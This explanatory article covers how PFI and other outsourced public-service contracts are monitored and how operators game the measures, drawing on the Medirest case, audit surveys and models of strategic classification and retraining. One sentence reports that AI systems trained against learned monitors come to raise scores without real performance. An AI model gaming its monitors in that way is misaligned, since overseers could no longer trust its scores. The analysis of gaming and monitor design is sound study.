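# Automated performance monitoring of outsourced public services, and how operators game it

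## How outsourced public services are measured and paid

Many governments pay private companies to run public services such as cleaning hospitals, cooking for patients, maintaining schools, collecting rubbish and guarding prisons. The contracts usually tie part of the payment to measured performance, so a caterer that keeps food past its date should earn a little less that month. Traditionally, inspectors have measured performance with checklists, and companies have kept their own logbooks. Electronic recorders now do some of the measuring, and AI systems have begun to do a small share. With any of these methods, a company may find a way to raise its score without improving the service, which researchers call gaming.

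The authority is the public body that buys a service, such as a city council or a hospital trust, and the operator is the company that delivers it. Some of the longest contracts between them are public-private partnerships (PPPs). NISTA (2026), the British government's infrastructure body, uses the World Bank's definition: a long-term contract in which a private party provides a public asset or service, carries significant risk and management responsibility, and is paid based on performance. In Britain the main form was the Private Finance Initiative (PFI). Investors set up a company that borrowed the money to build a hospital or a school, then ran the building for 25 to 30 years in return for a regular fee. Authorities signed an estimated 700 of these contracts between the early 1990s and 2018, according to *What are we to do about self reporting in PFI contracts?* (Williams, 2023), and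 many have years left to run.

### From the annual fee to the monthly payment

A PFI contract fixes an annual fee, the unitary charge, which covers everything from loan repayments to maintenance. The authority pays in monthly instalments, but the sum it actually pays each month is a different figure. In simplified form:

monthly payment = (annual charge, adjusted for inflation ÷ 12) − deductions + costs that the contract passes on, such as energy

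A deduction is money that the authority withholds because the service fell short. If a room is unusable, the authority deducts for unavailability, and if the whole building is out of use, the authority typically pays nothing for that period. Smaller lapses fall under key performance indicators (KPIs), measures in the contract such as the time taken to answer a repair request or the cleanliness of a corridor. A missed KPI brings failure points, a deduction or both. NISTA notes that even an operator that missed every KPI would usually lose only a small proportion of the fee.

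In April 2008 Mid Essex Hospital Services NHS Trust hired the catering company Medirest. This was not a PFI project, but the trust took the contract's payment rules from a standard PFI form. The High Court judgment in *Compass Group UK and Ireland Ltd (t/a Medirest) v Mid Essex Hospital* (Cranston, 2012) describes those rules. The trust owed Medirest £178,119 a month in the first year. Each minor failure carried a £5 deduction and 2 failure points, each medium failure £15 and 6 points, and each major failure £30 and 20 points. The trust could end the contract if Medirest received more than 1,400 points within six months. Medirest also had a set period after each failure to show that it had put the matter right. If it could not, the same deduction fell due again and a new period began.

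Medirest had to monitor its own work and send the trust a report within five business days of the end of each month. The report had to list every failure, when it began and ended, and the resulting deductions and points. The trust could carry out its own inspections and compare them with Medirest's report. For July 2008, Medirest counted 46 points and £75 of deductions, while the trust counted 3,264 points and £3,570 of deductions.

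The gap had widened by March 2009, when the trust's total reached £590,117. In April, Medirest put the figure at £37,365. Much of the difference came from a disagreement over when a failure ends. The trust wanted an email or similar proof that a fault had been fixed, in several cases even where its own senior staff had watched Medirest fix it, and it counted the failure as continuing until the proof came. A box of out-of-date ketchup sachets had led to a deduction of £46,320, although it was removed from the cupboard as soon as the trust found it. A survey in late 2008 found patients very satisfied with the food, though only 70 answered.

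The trust withheld money, and both sides tried to terminate the contract. At trial, Cranston ruled that the trust's calculations had breached its duty to cooperate in good faith. Local Government Lawyer's *Articles of good faith* reports that the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned that ruling in March 2013. According to RPC's *Court of Appeal's opinion on good faith clauses*, Lord Justice Jackson thought that a public authority delivering vital services to vulnerable people could not be criticised if it found cause to award the full number of points.

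Few months end in a dispute. When one arises under a PFI contract, the two sides commonly have to consult each other first, then go to an independent expert, and only after that to arbitration or the courts. NISTA's *Summary of the guidance*, updated in August 2026, treats serious disputes as the exception. Often there are no deductions to dispute. The National Audit Office (2010) found that 53 per cent of the hospital trusts it examined had charged none in 2008–09.

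### Why the operator keeps its own score

Most PFI contracts rely on self-monitoring, as Medirest's did, in which the operator records its own performance, reports its own failures and calculates its own deductions. The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) describes the PFI model as designed this way. The Global Infrastructure Hub, which the G20 set up, calls self-monitoring typical of PPPs internationally.

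Operators report on their own performance for practical reasons. PFI contracts specify results, such as a ward at the right temperature, and leave the method to the operator. The operator usually runs the help desk that takes fault reports, and it holds the maintenance records, so it already has most of the information. The authority often has nobody to gather it independently. Wilken (2023), in *Reporting and Monitoring*, a barrister's account of PFI claims, points out that when a building left the public sector, its staff usually went with it, so the authority lost the expertise needed to check the reports.

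The term "self-monitoring" has probably made this worse. For the *White Fraiser Report* (2023), the infrastructure specialists White and Fraiser reviewed the state of PFI relationships for the government and interviewed more than 160 people. They heard that budget-holders had cut monitoring staff in the belief that a self-monitoring contract needs no monitor. White and Fraiser prefer the term "self-reporting", because the authority still has to do the monitoring.

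The operator has a conflict of interest because its own report determines how much money it loses. Its investors are paid from the fee last, after suppliers and lenders, so any deduction that the operator cannot pass on to a subcontractor reduces their return. Williams points out that an operator has reason both to leave failures out of its report and to monitor in a way that makes it unlikely to discover them, since it cannot report a failure it does not know about. Wilken notes that many contracts allow deductions for defects only one or two months back, so a fault that stays hidden longer may cost the operator nothing.

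Public bodies told White and Fraiser that some operators had long faced few or no deductions despite poor performance. The reviewers promised anonymity and named no projects, so outsiders cannot check these accounts, and the public bodies had an interest in complaining. Still, the examples were clearest where an authority had recently started monitoring the help desk for itself and had found faults missing from the reports.

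Contracts contain some safeguards. Under Medirest's contract, a missing monthly report itself counted as a failure and attracted points. An authority can sample the help-desk log or make the spot checks that the Global Infrastructure Hub recommends, and some PPP contracts let it increase its own monitoring at the operator's expense, but all of this requires staff. The authority is also not neutral, because every deduction saves it money. Operators complained to White and Fraiser that authorities saved up faults and reported them to the help desk all at once. They also complained about consultants whose fees, the operators believed, rose with the deductions the consultants secured.

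### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising the measured score without improving the service in the way the score is meant to show. Operators can do this because a score covers only part of a service. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, compares government by targets to synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

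An operator that cleans badly and reports it accurately is not gaming the system, and neither is one that fails to report properly because it misread its contract. Medirest, for example, sent no reports for the first three months because it thought that a settling-in period excused it. From August to October 2008, however, it reported no failures at all, saying that it and the trust disagreed about how to count them. Cranston rejected this excuse and found a breach of contract. Whether Medirest was also gaming the system depends on what its managers intended, which cannot be determined from the lack of reported failures alone.

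Recorded failures can rise without the service getting worse. When Medirest improved its monitoring in early 2009, it found and logged more failures, but the points and deductions fell because staff fixed most of the faults quickly and logged the repairs.

A lawful response to a badly written measure is a separate case, and it may or may not be gaming. Suppose a contract requires two bin collections a day on each ward. An operator that collects at eight and at four, while the bins overflow at noon, has done what the authority asked for, and the authority should have asked for something else. An operator that collects at eight and again at ten past eight has also kept to the letter of the contract, but it is gaming the measure, even if no court would find a breach, because it chose those times to score with little effort, knowing the second round would be useless.

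Real contracts leave plenty of room to argue over which of these cases applies. NISTA's *PFI Contract Management Gaps and Ambiguities* (2026) lists missing documents, ambiguous terms and unworkable provisions among the common problems, and Wilken describes contracts whose KPIs were to be agreed later but never were. Some maintenance firms told White and Fraiser that strict enforcement had forced them to put compliance ahead of what people in the building needed. A nurse may see that as gaming, while the firm would say the authority had left it no choice.

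The forms of gaming are easiest to see in a hypothetical contract under which an operator handles repairs at a hospital. The operator must finish 95 per cent of urgent jobs within four hours, and it loses money in any month when it falls short.

The crudest method is to falsify the record. For example, a technician repairs a lift at 6 p.m., but someone records the repair as finished at 3:30. A supervisor who doesn't want to enter a false time can instead reclassify the case, for example by changing a leaking pipe from urgent to routine, which extends the time limit to five days. If the contract defines "urgent" loosely, it may be hard to prove that the new label is wrong.

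Output distortion can occur even when every entry in the performance records is true. For example, an operator may speed up repairs by moving its engineers to urgent calls from yearly ventilation checks, which no KPI covers, and let the ventilation deteriorate as a result.

Threshold effects are clusters of results just on the passing side of a target. Under a four-hour limit, jobs that could take one hour finish after three hours and fifty minutes, because extra speed earns nothing, and a job that has missed the limit waits until the next day. Such a cluster can also appear when staff hurry to meet the deadline or falsify the times, so the pattern alone does not reveal its cause. Ratchet effects occur when the authority bases next year's target on this year's result, which gives a crew that could manage 99 per cent good reason to stop at 96.

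An authority can catch some of this with a back-check, in which someone independent of the first measurer measures a sample of cases again. The authority may discover the false time on the lift repair this way, but it will find nothing wrong with the repair log of the operator that neglected the ventilation, because that log is accurate.

### Inspectors, recorders and learned monitors

Human inspectors visit a site and judge what they see. Even with the 49-point check sheet that the Mid Essex trust used for its wards, a person still had to decide whether a given kitchen was clean. Inspectors can notice things that no one thought to put on the sheet, but they are expensive, see only a small sample, and have to get along with the people they inspect. Several authorities admitted to White and Fraiser that cordial relations had made it harder to judge performance.

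An automated recorder measures one quantity and applies a fixed rule to it. A GPS tracker logs a refuse lorry's position, or a time stamp shows when a cleaner scanned a tag on a door, and the rule might count any arrival after eight o'clock as late. The recorder can cover every shift, and both parties to the contract can read the rule in advance. But the GPS tracker doesn't record whether anyone emptied the bins.

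A learned monitor is a model that gets its standard from examples. Its developers might train it on thousands of photographs of streets that people have labelled clean or dirty, and it then scores new photographs. This can automate judgements that nobody could write down as a rule. However, neither the authority nor the operator can read the standard, and the model may misjudge scenes unlike its examples. An operator can still learn by trial what passes. The authority may also have a legal difficulty. Wilken expects operators to resist any deduction based on unclear terms, and a score that nobody can explain seems open to the same objection.

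One contract can combine all of these, with a model scoring time-stamped photographs and an inspector reviewing the doubtful cases. If the operator's own staff choose where to point the camera, the operator is still partly monitoring itself, however good the model is.

### What governments use AI for

Governments so far use AI mostly for contract paperwork. A 2023 study of AI functions on public procurement platforms, cited in the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, found that 54 per cent of the products supported planning before a tender and 31 per cent supported the tender itself. Only 4 per cent dealt with the supply phase, when the operator is at work, and the rest covered the whole cycle. The figures count what platforms offered, which may differ from what authorities used.

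*AI in public procurement*, a newer list published by the Open Contracting Partnership in July 2026, shows a similar pattern across 37 government uses, several of them pilots. Most of the systems extract data from documents, classify spending, answer questions or look for signs of fraud in tenders. Brazil's Alice, for example, scans federal purchases every day for irregularities. According to the OECD, its scans of nearly 191,000 purchases led to 203 audits in 2023.

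A few of the 37 deal with contracts already under way. A Finnish government service centre uses bots to check that incoming invoices are complete. San Antonio, Texas, piloted a tool that extracts renewal dates and payment terms from contracts, after the city lost track of them and missed savings as a result. The closest to performance monitoring is a system that keeps updating a risk profile of each supplier to the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. None of the 37 scores the service an operator delivers on site, but the list is a selection and omits at least one system that does something similar, Mumbai's AI monitor for drain cleaning.

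## Theory: what models predict about an operator facing a monitor

Few AI systems score operators' work so far, so predictions of how operators will respond rest largely on theory. Most of that theory comes from economics, which treats a contract like Medirest's as one between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The principal can't see everything the agent does, so it pays for some measure of the results. In the textbook model the agent has a single task, and the main drawback of performance pay is that luck and measurement error make the agent's income unpredictable. In this model, an authority with a precise measure should tie a lot of money to it.

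### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks, and its advice on incentive pay differs from that of single-task models. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher may work harder at the basic skills being tested and drop curiosity and writing, which the test leaves out. A hospital operator paid for urgent repairs but not for ventilation checks has the same incentive to neglect the checks.

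Suppose that repairs are measurable and ventilation work isn't. Leaving risk aside, the best payment per unit of measured work is

payment rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the authority of a little more repair work, and B₂ that of a little more ventilation work. C₁₂ is how much extra repair work raises the operator's cost of doing a little more ventilation work, and C₂₂ is how much extra ventilation work raises that same cost. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of ventilation work the operator drops for each extra repair. If a repair is worth £10, a ventilation check is worth £8 and each extra repair displaces half a check, the authority should pay £6 per repair. If a check is worth £20 instead, it should pay nothing. The full formula also lowers the payment per repair when the measure is noisy and the operator dislikes risk.

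All this assumes that the tasks compete for the same staff and hours, which makes C₁₂ positive. If an engineer could easily check the ventilation while repairing something in the same plant room, C₁₂ might be negative, and the authority should pay more than £10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used the model to explain why penalties for lateness often appear in commercial construction contracts but rarely in home remodelling contracts, although remodelling delays are common and disruptive. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get a fast, careless job. In the extreme case, where the job is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure and the builder can shift effort freely between speed and quality, a fixed fee is better than any bonus for speed.

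That result assumes that a builder paid a flat fee will still do a reasonable amount of work, because people enjoy working up to a point. This is more plausible for a teacher than for a company whose investors keep what is left of the fee after costs. For an outsourced service, Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies seem more useful. The authority can measure quality alongside quantity, or give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A PFI contract that gives one operator both repairs and long-term upkeep combines tasks that the second remedy would separate.

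A measure can also mislead within a single task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that when pay depends on something other than the principal's actual objective, the incentives will generally be imperfect even if the agent is indifferent to risk. How well such a contract works depends on the relationship between the measure and the objective. If a KPI counts the rooms cleaned each day, cleaners may know that a spill outside the operating theatre matters more this morning than dust in a storeroom, but each room counts once and the storeroom is quicker. The count may have tracked hygiene well for years before pay depended on it. Once it does, the incentive works well only if the rooms that are easiest to add to the count are also the most useful ones to clean.

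### A worked example of checking

Gaming fits into this framework as a second task, one that the authority would prefer the operator not to do. Suppose that an operator chooses an amount of real service, q, and an amount of gaming, g. The monitor can't tell them apart, so the score is q + g, and the authority pays p per point. Independent checks catch some of the gaming, and the expected fine is f per unit, meaning the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. The operator's costs are ½(q + g)² + ½q² + ½g². Its profit is therefore

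profit = p(q + g) − fg − ½(q + g)² − ½q² − ½g²

The operator will add service until one more unit would bring in no more than it costs, and likewise with gaming. Setting the derivative of profit to zero, for q and then for g, gives

2q + g = p

q + 2g = p − f

Adding the two equations and dividing by three gives the score, (2p − f)/3. Subtracting the score from each equation then gives

q = (p + f)/3

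g = (p − 2f)/3

At a payment of 6 per point, the results are as follows.

| Expected fine per unit of gaming | Real service | Gaming | Score | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 9.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

A fine of 2 raises real service by a third but lowers the score by a sixth, so an authority that judged its new checks by the score would wrongly conclude that they had made the service worse.

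Real service rises because the cost term ½(q + g)² makes service and gaming substitutes. A supervisor who spends an hour doctoring the log has one hour less for the wards, so when the fine discourages doctoring, service becomes cheaper to provide. Without that term, the equations separate into q = p and g = p − f, and a fine of 2 would cut gaming from 6 to 4 but leave service at 6. If gaming made real work cheaper, perhaps because supervisors hired to tidy up the logs also ran the wards better, checking would reduce service.

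In the example, the score falls because the operator adds only half a unit of service for each unit of gaming it gives up. It does so because an extra unit of service raises the cost of the next unit of service by 2, while an extra unit of gaming raises it by only 1. If gaming raised that cost by more than service did, the operator would add more service than the gaming it gave up, and the score would rise. So a falling score doesn't prove that the checks are working either, and the authority needs a separate measure of q.

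Gaming also affects how much the authority should pay per point. Suppose each unit of real service is worth 12 to the authority, and the best rate is the one that maximizes both parties' combined gains, ignoring the cost of checking. If gaming were impossible, the best rate would be 12. With unchecked gaming it is 6, because half of the points paid for come from gaming. With an expected fine of 2, the best rate rises to 7, and the operator delivers 3 units of service and 1 of gaming. The score is still 4, as it was before the checks began, but real service has risen from 2 units to 3.

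Real checks cost money and sometimes accuse honest operators. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models both problems. In a simple version of the model, accuracy is highest when the checks are just strong enough to stop the gaming, which in the table happens at a fine of 3. Stronger checks deter nobody else and only produce more false accusations. When operators differ in how much they lose if caught, it is usually best to tolerate some gaming by those who lose least, because deterring them would cost too much. Some remaining gaming is therefore not a sign that the checks have failed.

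In the same model, the chance of detection is separate from the penalty. A one-in-ten chance of losing £1,000 deters a risk-neutral operator as well as an even chance of losing £200. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a decision-maker who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose rare checks and the harshest penalties allowed, while one who counts that harm will check more and punish less. An authority that has cut its monitoring staff and keeps whatever it deducts has good reason to choose rare checks and harsh penalties.

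### What the contract leaves out

The fine in the worked example applies to all gaming, but an operator can often save money without breaking any term of the contract. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when this makes outsourcing a bad idea. In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also damages quality, or into improving quality. The contract can't specify either in advance. A private contractor can cut costs without permission, but to earn anything from an improvement it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, which takes half of the gain. A public manager needs permission to cut costs or to improve quality.

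Suppose that effort worth e on cutting costs saves 4√e and does damage worth e. A private contractor ignores the damage and maximises 4√e − e, so it chooses e = 4. It saves 8, but the effort and the damage are each worth 4, so society is no better off. The best choice for society is e = 1, which produces a net gain of 2. A public manager who can't easily be replaced gets half of the saving net of damage, chooses e = 0.44 and produces a net gain of 1.78. A manager whom the government could replace at no loss would get none of the saving and so would make no effort.

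In general, the contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public manager does too little of both. Private provision always costs less in this model, but quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should outsource rubbish collection, where careless cost-cutting does little harm. They also favour private weapons suppliers, since a buyer can test a weapon against a written specification, but they argue against private maximum-security prisons.

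Their discussion of prisons shows how a long contract can still leave out something important. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of them mandatory. The food standards covered the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. The mandatory standard on force allowed guards to use it only as a last resort, in cases such as justified self-defence or preventing escapes. The standards contained little about what sort of people the guards should be, though guards account for much of a prison's costs.

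The evidence that private prisons used this freedom badly was thin. Over 15 months, one private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two public ones reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators thought that all three prisons were very good and that the difference might come from how they reported injuries. A prison that records every injury will look worse than one that doesn't, and three prisons are too few to settle the question.

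Hart and colleagues' assumption that public managers have weaker incentives because they are easier to replace than private ones is also open to dispute. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* instead attributes these weak incentives to a lack of control rights, which public managers lack because governments have reason to give them softer budgets. Under either explanation, a private contractor may cut what the contract doesn't mention. Competition could reduce this danger if users could switch providers, but a patient can't choose who cleans the ward, and a PFI contract lasts for decades.

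Better monitoring could let a contract specify things it previously couldn't. If a model can score a street's cleanliness from photographs, the authority can pay for cleanliness instead of for the number of sweepers. The operator would then look for savings in whatever the photographs don't show, or for ways to make the street look cleaner in them than it is.

### When the operator can learn what passes

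In the worked example, each unit of gaming always adds one point to the score. An operator facing a learned monitor may find a trick that scores better than real work if it tries enough of them. If each unit of gaming instead adds a points, the second equation becomes q + 2g = ap − f, and the first stays the same. With p = 6 and no fine, raising a from 1 to 1.5 cuts real service from 2 to 1 and increases gaming from 2 to 4, while the score rises from 4 to 7. If the authority improves the monitor until a falls to 0.5, gaming stops and service rises to 3, just as it would with a fine of 3. Experimenters have since measured a similar divergence between score and real performance in AI systems trained against learned monitors.

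Computer scientists have studied how to build such a monitor as a problem of strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' homes. Books predict success at school, but parents who know the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody will read. The paper models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, which accepts some inputs and rejects others. Contestant sees the classifier and may change the input, but doing so reduces Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will change a rejected input to get it accepted if the change reduces the payoff by less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original input.

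One solution is to raise the pass mark. Suppose that a model scores photographs of streets, with clean streets getting at least 70 and dirty ones less. Faking a point costs a contractor £10 and a pass is worth £150. No contractor will spend more than £150 on faking, so a pass mark of 85 excludes every dirty street. But a contractor whose clean street scores 75 must now also spend £100 on faking, or clean well beyond what the authority needs. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if honest operators already have the highest possible score, as they might on a KPI that stops at 100 per cent, no pass mark will separate them from operators who can fake that score cheaply. Checking may be very valuable in that case.

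Hardt and colleagues showed how to efficiently learn a nearly optimal classifier when gaming costs have a simple structure, as in the books example, where the party being classified pays for the difference between its original and altered states. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. Researchers have since tested a manipulation-proof scoring rule on people in Kenya.

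With arbitrary costs, however, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to classifiers that are only locally optimal, under a similar assumption. These results concern the worst case, which an authority with a handful of KPIs may never encounter.

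Checks can be hard to allocate because the value of one depends on which others are made. If the authority checks only for false repair times, an operator with a late repair to hide will reclassify the job instead, so checking for one way of hiding a late repair is worth much more when the authority also checks for the other. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which methods to check for under a fixed inspection limit is NP-hard when there are many methods and operators can use different sets of them. With few methods, a computer can find the exact answer.

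### Retraining the monitor

When a monitor stops working, the usual response is to retrain it on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed what happens when each new model changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the behaviour it brings about, so retraining it produces the same model again. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error of any model after everyone has responded to it. A stable model may not be optimal, because a different model might bring about behaviour that is easier to predict.

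Sometimes there is no stable model. One of the paper's small examples applies to inspection. Suppose a city's model predicts the probability that a cleaning depot will fail, and inspectors visit whenever that probability is at least one half. Depots clean properly only when they expect a visit. If the model predicts failure, the inspectors come, the depot passes and the city retrains the model to predict success. The next month nobody visits, the depot fails and retraining switches the prediction back to failure, so the cycle repeats forever.

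The model with the smallest squared error always predicts exactly one half, which keeps inspectors visiting the depots. A model that always predicted failure would produce equally clean depots, but all its predictions would be wrong. An authority that wants clean depots therefore shouldn't choose its monitor by predictive accuracy alone.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε measures how strongly behaviour shifts when the model changes, β measures how quickly the slope of the error function changes with the data and the model, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the current model and the stable one by at most εβ/γ, so a value of 0.5 means the distance at least halves every time. If the value is 1 or more, retraining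 can fail to converge. If the error also doesn't change too abruptly with the data, any stable model is close to an optimal one, and it gets closer as ε shrinks. Retraining a monitor therefore works when operators respond only a little to each change in it.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that this approach assumes smooth responses and doesn't model what people want or what gaming costs them. That makes it general, but its assumptions don't fit outsourced services well. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice brings the same response twice. An operator under a long contract keeps learning, and may game the same model in year three in ways it hadn't thought of in year one.

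This account of strategic behaviour also assumes that the model is retrained on true outcomes. In a city, someone has to visit the streets to establish them. If contractors supply the photographs and the people labelling them never visit the street, retraining will teach the model to accept any trick that also fools people. Back-checks on a random sample of streets would supply better labels, but the authority would then need some of the inspectors that the monitor was meant to replace.

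### When a score rewards real work

In Hardt and colleagues' model, everything Contestant does to change the input is gaming, but a cleaning contractor can also raise its score by cleaning. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a scoring rule can get people to choose useful effort. Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Cheating raises only the test score and copying only the homework score, while studying raises both.

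A cleaning contract might likewise use a photograph score and a count of complaints. Suppose that an hour of cleaning adds 2 points to each score. An hour spent staging photographs adds 3 points to the photograph score alone, and an hour spent talking people out of complaining adds 3 to the complaints score alone. Gaming is the quickest way to raise either score, but matching an hour of cleaning on both takes 80 minutes, 40 on each trick. If the overall score is the average of the two, an hour of cleaning adds 2 points and an hour of either trick adds 1.5, so the operator cleans. The same holds as long as the photograph score has between a third and two thirds of the weight. Outside that range, one of the tricks adds more points than cleaning.

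Now suppose that each trick adds 5 points an hour. The operator can match an hour of cleaning with 24 minutes of each trick and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no scoring rule can then make the operator clean, as long as higher scores on the measures never lead to a worse result. They also prove that if any such rule can induce a given mix of effort, some weighted sum can too. So a learned monitor that combines the same measures in a more elaborate way can't induce useful effort that no weighted sum could. Its advantage would have to come from new measures that real work improves and tricks don't.

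These measures need to come from separate sources. If the operator both takes the photographs and runs the help desk, one dishonest manager may improve both scores at once. A trick that adds 3 points an hour to each score earns as much in 40 minutes as cleaning does in an hour, so using both measures no longer protects against gaming. The model also assumes that the authority knows how many points each activity earns, which operators discover by trial when they face a learned monitor.

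### Keeping the criteria secret

An authority could try to prevent this learning by keeping the criteria secret, or by choosing them at random after the work is done. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer made a formal case for choosing at random in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, only the agent knows which of its two tasks is easier. Because the agent is uncertain how much each task will count, it balances its effort between them.

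Suppose an operator has ten hours to divide between cleaning wards and cleaning corridors, and the authority will pay £1 per hour for only one of the two tasks. If the operator knows the authority will pay for wards, it won't clean the corridors. If a coin toss decides afterwards, an operator that dislikes risk will spend five hours on each and collect £5 for certain. But an operator that doesn't mind risk has no reason to split its time, because every division earns £5 on average. If corridors are slightly easier, it will clean only corridors. Random criteria therefore rely on the operator's dislike of risk, and operators will want a higher fee for bearing that risk. The case for random criteria is stronger when the operator has only a weak preference between the tasks and the authority badly needs both done.

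Secret criteria also don't stay secret. Hardt and colleagues note that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions, though they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accuracy. An operator that receives a score every month can learn from many such decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. When a contract comes up for renewal, the current operator will know what the monitor rewards, while its rivals will have to guess and may bid higher to cover the risk.

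Secrecy also makes it harder for operators to improve. A caterer whose score has dropped for no stated reason doesn't know whether to change the menu or the delivery times. As Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, a score that behaviour couldn't affect would be impossible to game, but it would give nobody a reason to do better. An operator that can't tell what affects its score has almost as little reason to improve.

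Hiding how often the authority checks can backfire too. In the worked example, suppose the expected fine is 2 but the operator, having heard of no checks, believes it is 1. Real service will be 2.33 instead of 2.67, and gaming will double from 0.67 to 1.33. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti likewise argue that, for concealed audits in general, if people underestimate the risk, announcing it deters more gaming for the same number of inspections. Secrecy could deter more gaming if operators overestimated the risk, but a few months without a fine would probably correct them.

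An authority can avoid most of these drawbacks by publishing the criteria and the rate of checking, and keeping only the dates and places secret. The operator then knows what good work is and what it will lose on average by gaming, but not which ward to prepare. Inspectors must arrive unannounced, which is difficult if the operator's own staff run the reception desk.

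## Surveys and audit data on how PFI contracts are monitored

The models of checking assume that an authority inspects at a steady rate and charges the operator for the failures it finds. British auditors have examined how far real authorities do either. The fullest survey is the National Audit Office's *The performance and management of hospital PFI contracts* (2010), which covered 76 hospital contracts in England costing £890 million a year. The auditors sent questionnaires to every trust and project company, and 99 per cent of the trusts answered. They also visited eight hospitals to interview managers and clinicians and review the monitoring systems.

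### What contract managers said

Sixty-seven per cent of trusts rated every service in their contract as at least satisfactory. The services most often rated below satisfactory were maintenance and the project company's own management. In 2008–09, 53 per cent of trusts charged no deductions. The other 35 trusts charged between £200 and £651,000 each, with a mean of £54,000. Deductions totalled about £1.9 million, or 0.2 per cent of what all the contracts cost that year.

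The ratings usually came from the trust's contract manager, who knows the contract best but has a reason to say that it is good value. The auditors acknowledged this and had reservations about the data, but concluded that most contracts were delivering the value expected of them. Their one partly independent source was a yearly inspection in which teams of NHS staff and patient representatives scored hospitals' food and surroundings. In 2009, PFI hospitals scored about the same as others. However, each trust chose its own patient representatives, and a hospital can score as well as others while falling short of its contract.

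Partnerships UK's *Report on Operational PFI Projects* (2006), an earlier survey commissioned by the Treasury, covered schools, roads, prisons and defence as well as hospitals. Of 390 contract managers, 105 replied. Of those, 66 per cent rated their operator's performance good or very good, and another 30 per cent rated it satisfactory. These results look better than the hospital results, but the managers gave one overall rating, whereas the hospital trusts rated each service separately and could single out the bad ones. The survey also can't show how common serious problems were, because nearly three quarters of the managers didn't reply.

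In nearly a third of the projects, the authority had never made a deduction. Where it had, managers were more likely to rate performance as unsatisfactory, so deductions bore some relation to the quality of the service as managers saw it. Thirty per cent of managers couldn't say how many deductions had exceeded £5,000, and 21 per cent couldn't say whether they had ever waived one.

### Good service or missing failures

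Low deductions may mean that the service was good, or that failures went unreported or unpunished. The total can't show which, because it depends on four things:

deductions = failures × share recorded × share charged × average charge

Suppose one hospital has 40 failures in a year, the operator records them all, and the trust deducts £50 for each. Another has 400 failures, but its operator records a fifth of them and the trust deducts £50 for half of those. Both trusts deduct £2,000.

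At University College London Hospitals, staff found the operator's help desk so inconsistent that they were reluctant to use it, and problems went unreported. Two of the eight hospitals that the auditors visited never checked the operator's data. In the survey, 36 per cent of trusts had less than one full-time person managing the contract, and in a further 12 per cent nobody spent even a day a week on it.

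Authorities also forgave failures they knew about. Six hospital trusts said they had not charged deductions they were entitled to, because they thought charging would harm the relationship or wouldn't improve the service. Oxford Radcliffe suspended its performance system for six weeks so that the operator could concentrate on wider problems. The auditors estimated that this cost the trust about £7,000 in deductions. In the Partnerships UK survey, nearly 30 per cent of managers had waived at least one deduction.

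*Service delivery and performance monitoring in PFI/PPP projects* (Robinson and Scott, 2009), which drew on interviews with people involved in PFI, argued that nobody can fully assess a monitoring scheme until the project is operating. Examples in the 2010 hospital report support this. East Lancashire Hospitals deducted only 47 pence when its operator failed to mend a tap on time. In Hereford, the operator decided that a deduction was cheaper than a temporary cooling system that would have kept an operating theatre open. Oxford Radcliffe could charge for certain portering failures only once in eight hours, so after one late trolley the operator had no financial reason to prevent more delays in that period.

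The National Audit Office concluded that deductions were low mainly because operators normally met their contracts, though it thought poor monitoring might explain the low figures at a minority of trusts. It cited the 77 per cent of trusts that considered their systems effective at reporting performance, and found that the hospitals it visited were generally able to audit those systems. This is reasonable evidence that most trusts weren't seeing disasters, but weaker evidence about smaller failures, because a manager who never sees the unreported ones will also think the system works. Investigators have caught some operators falsifying records, but a survey of managers can't measure how many went undetected.

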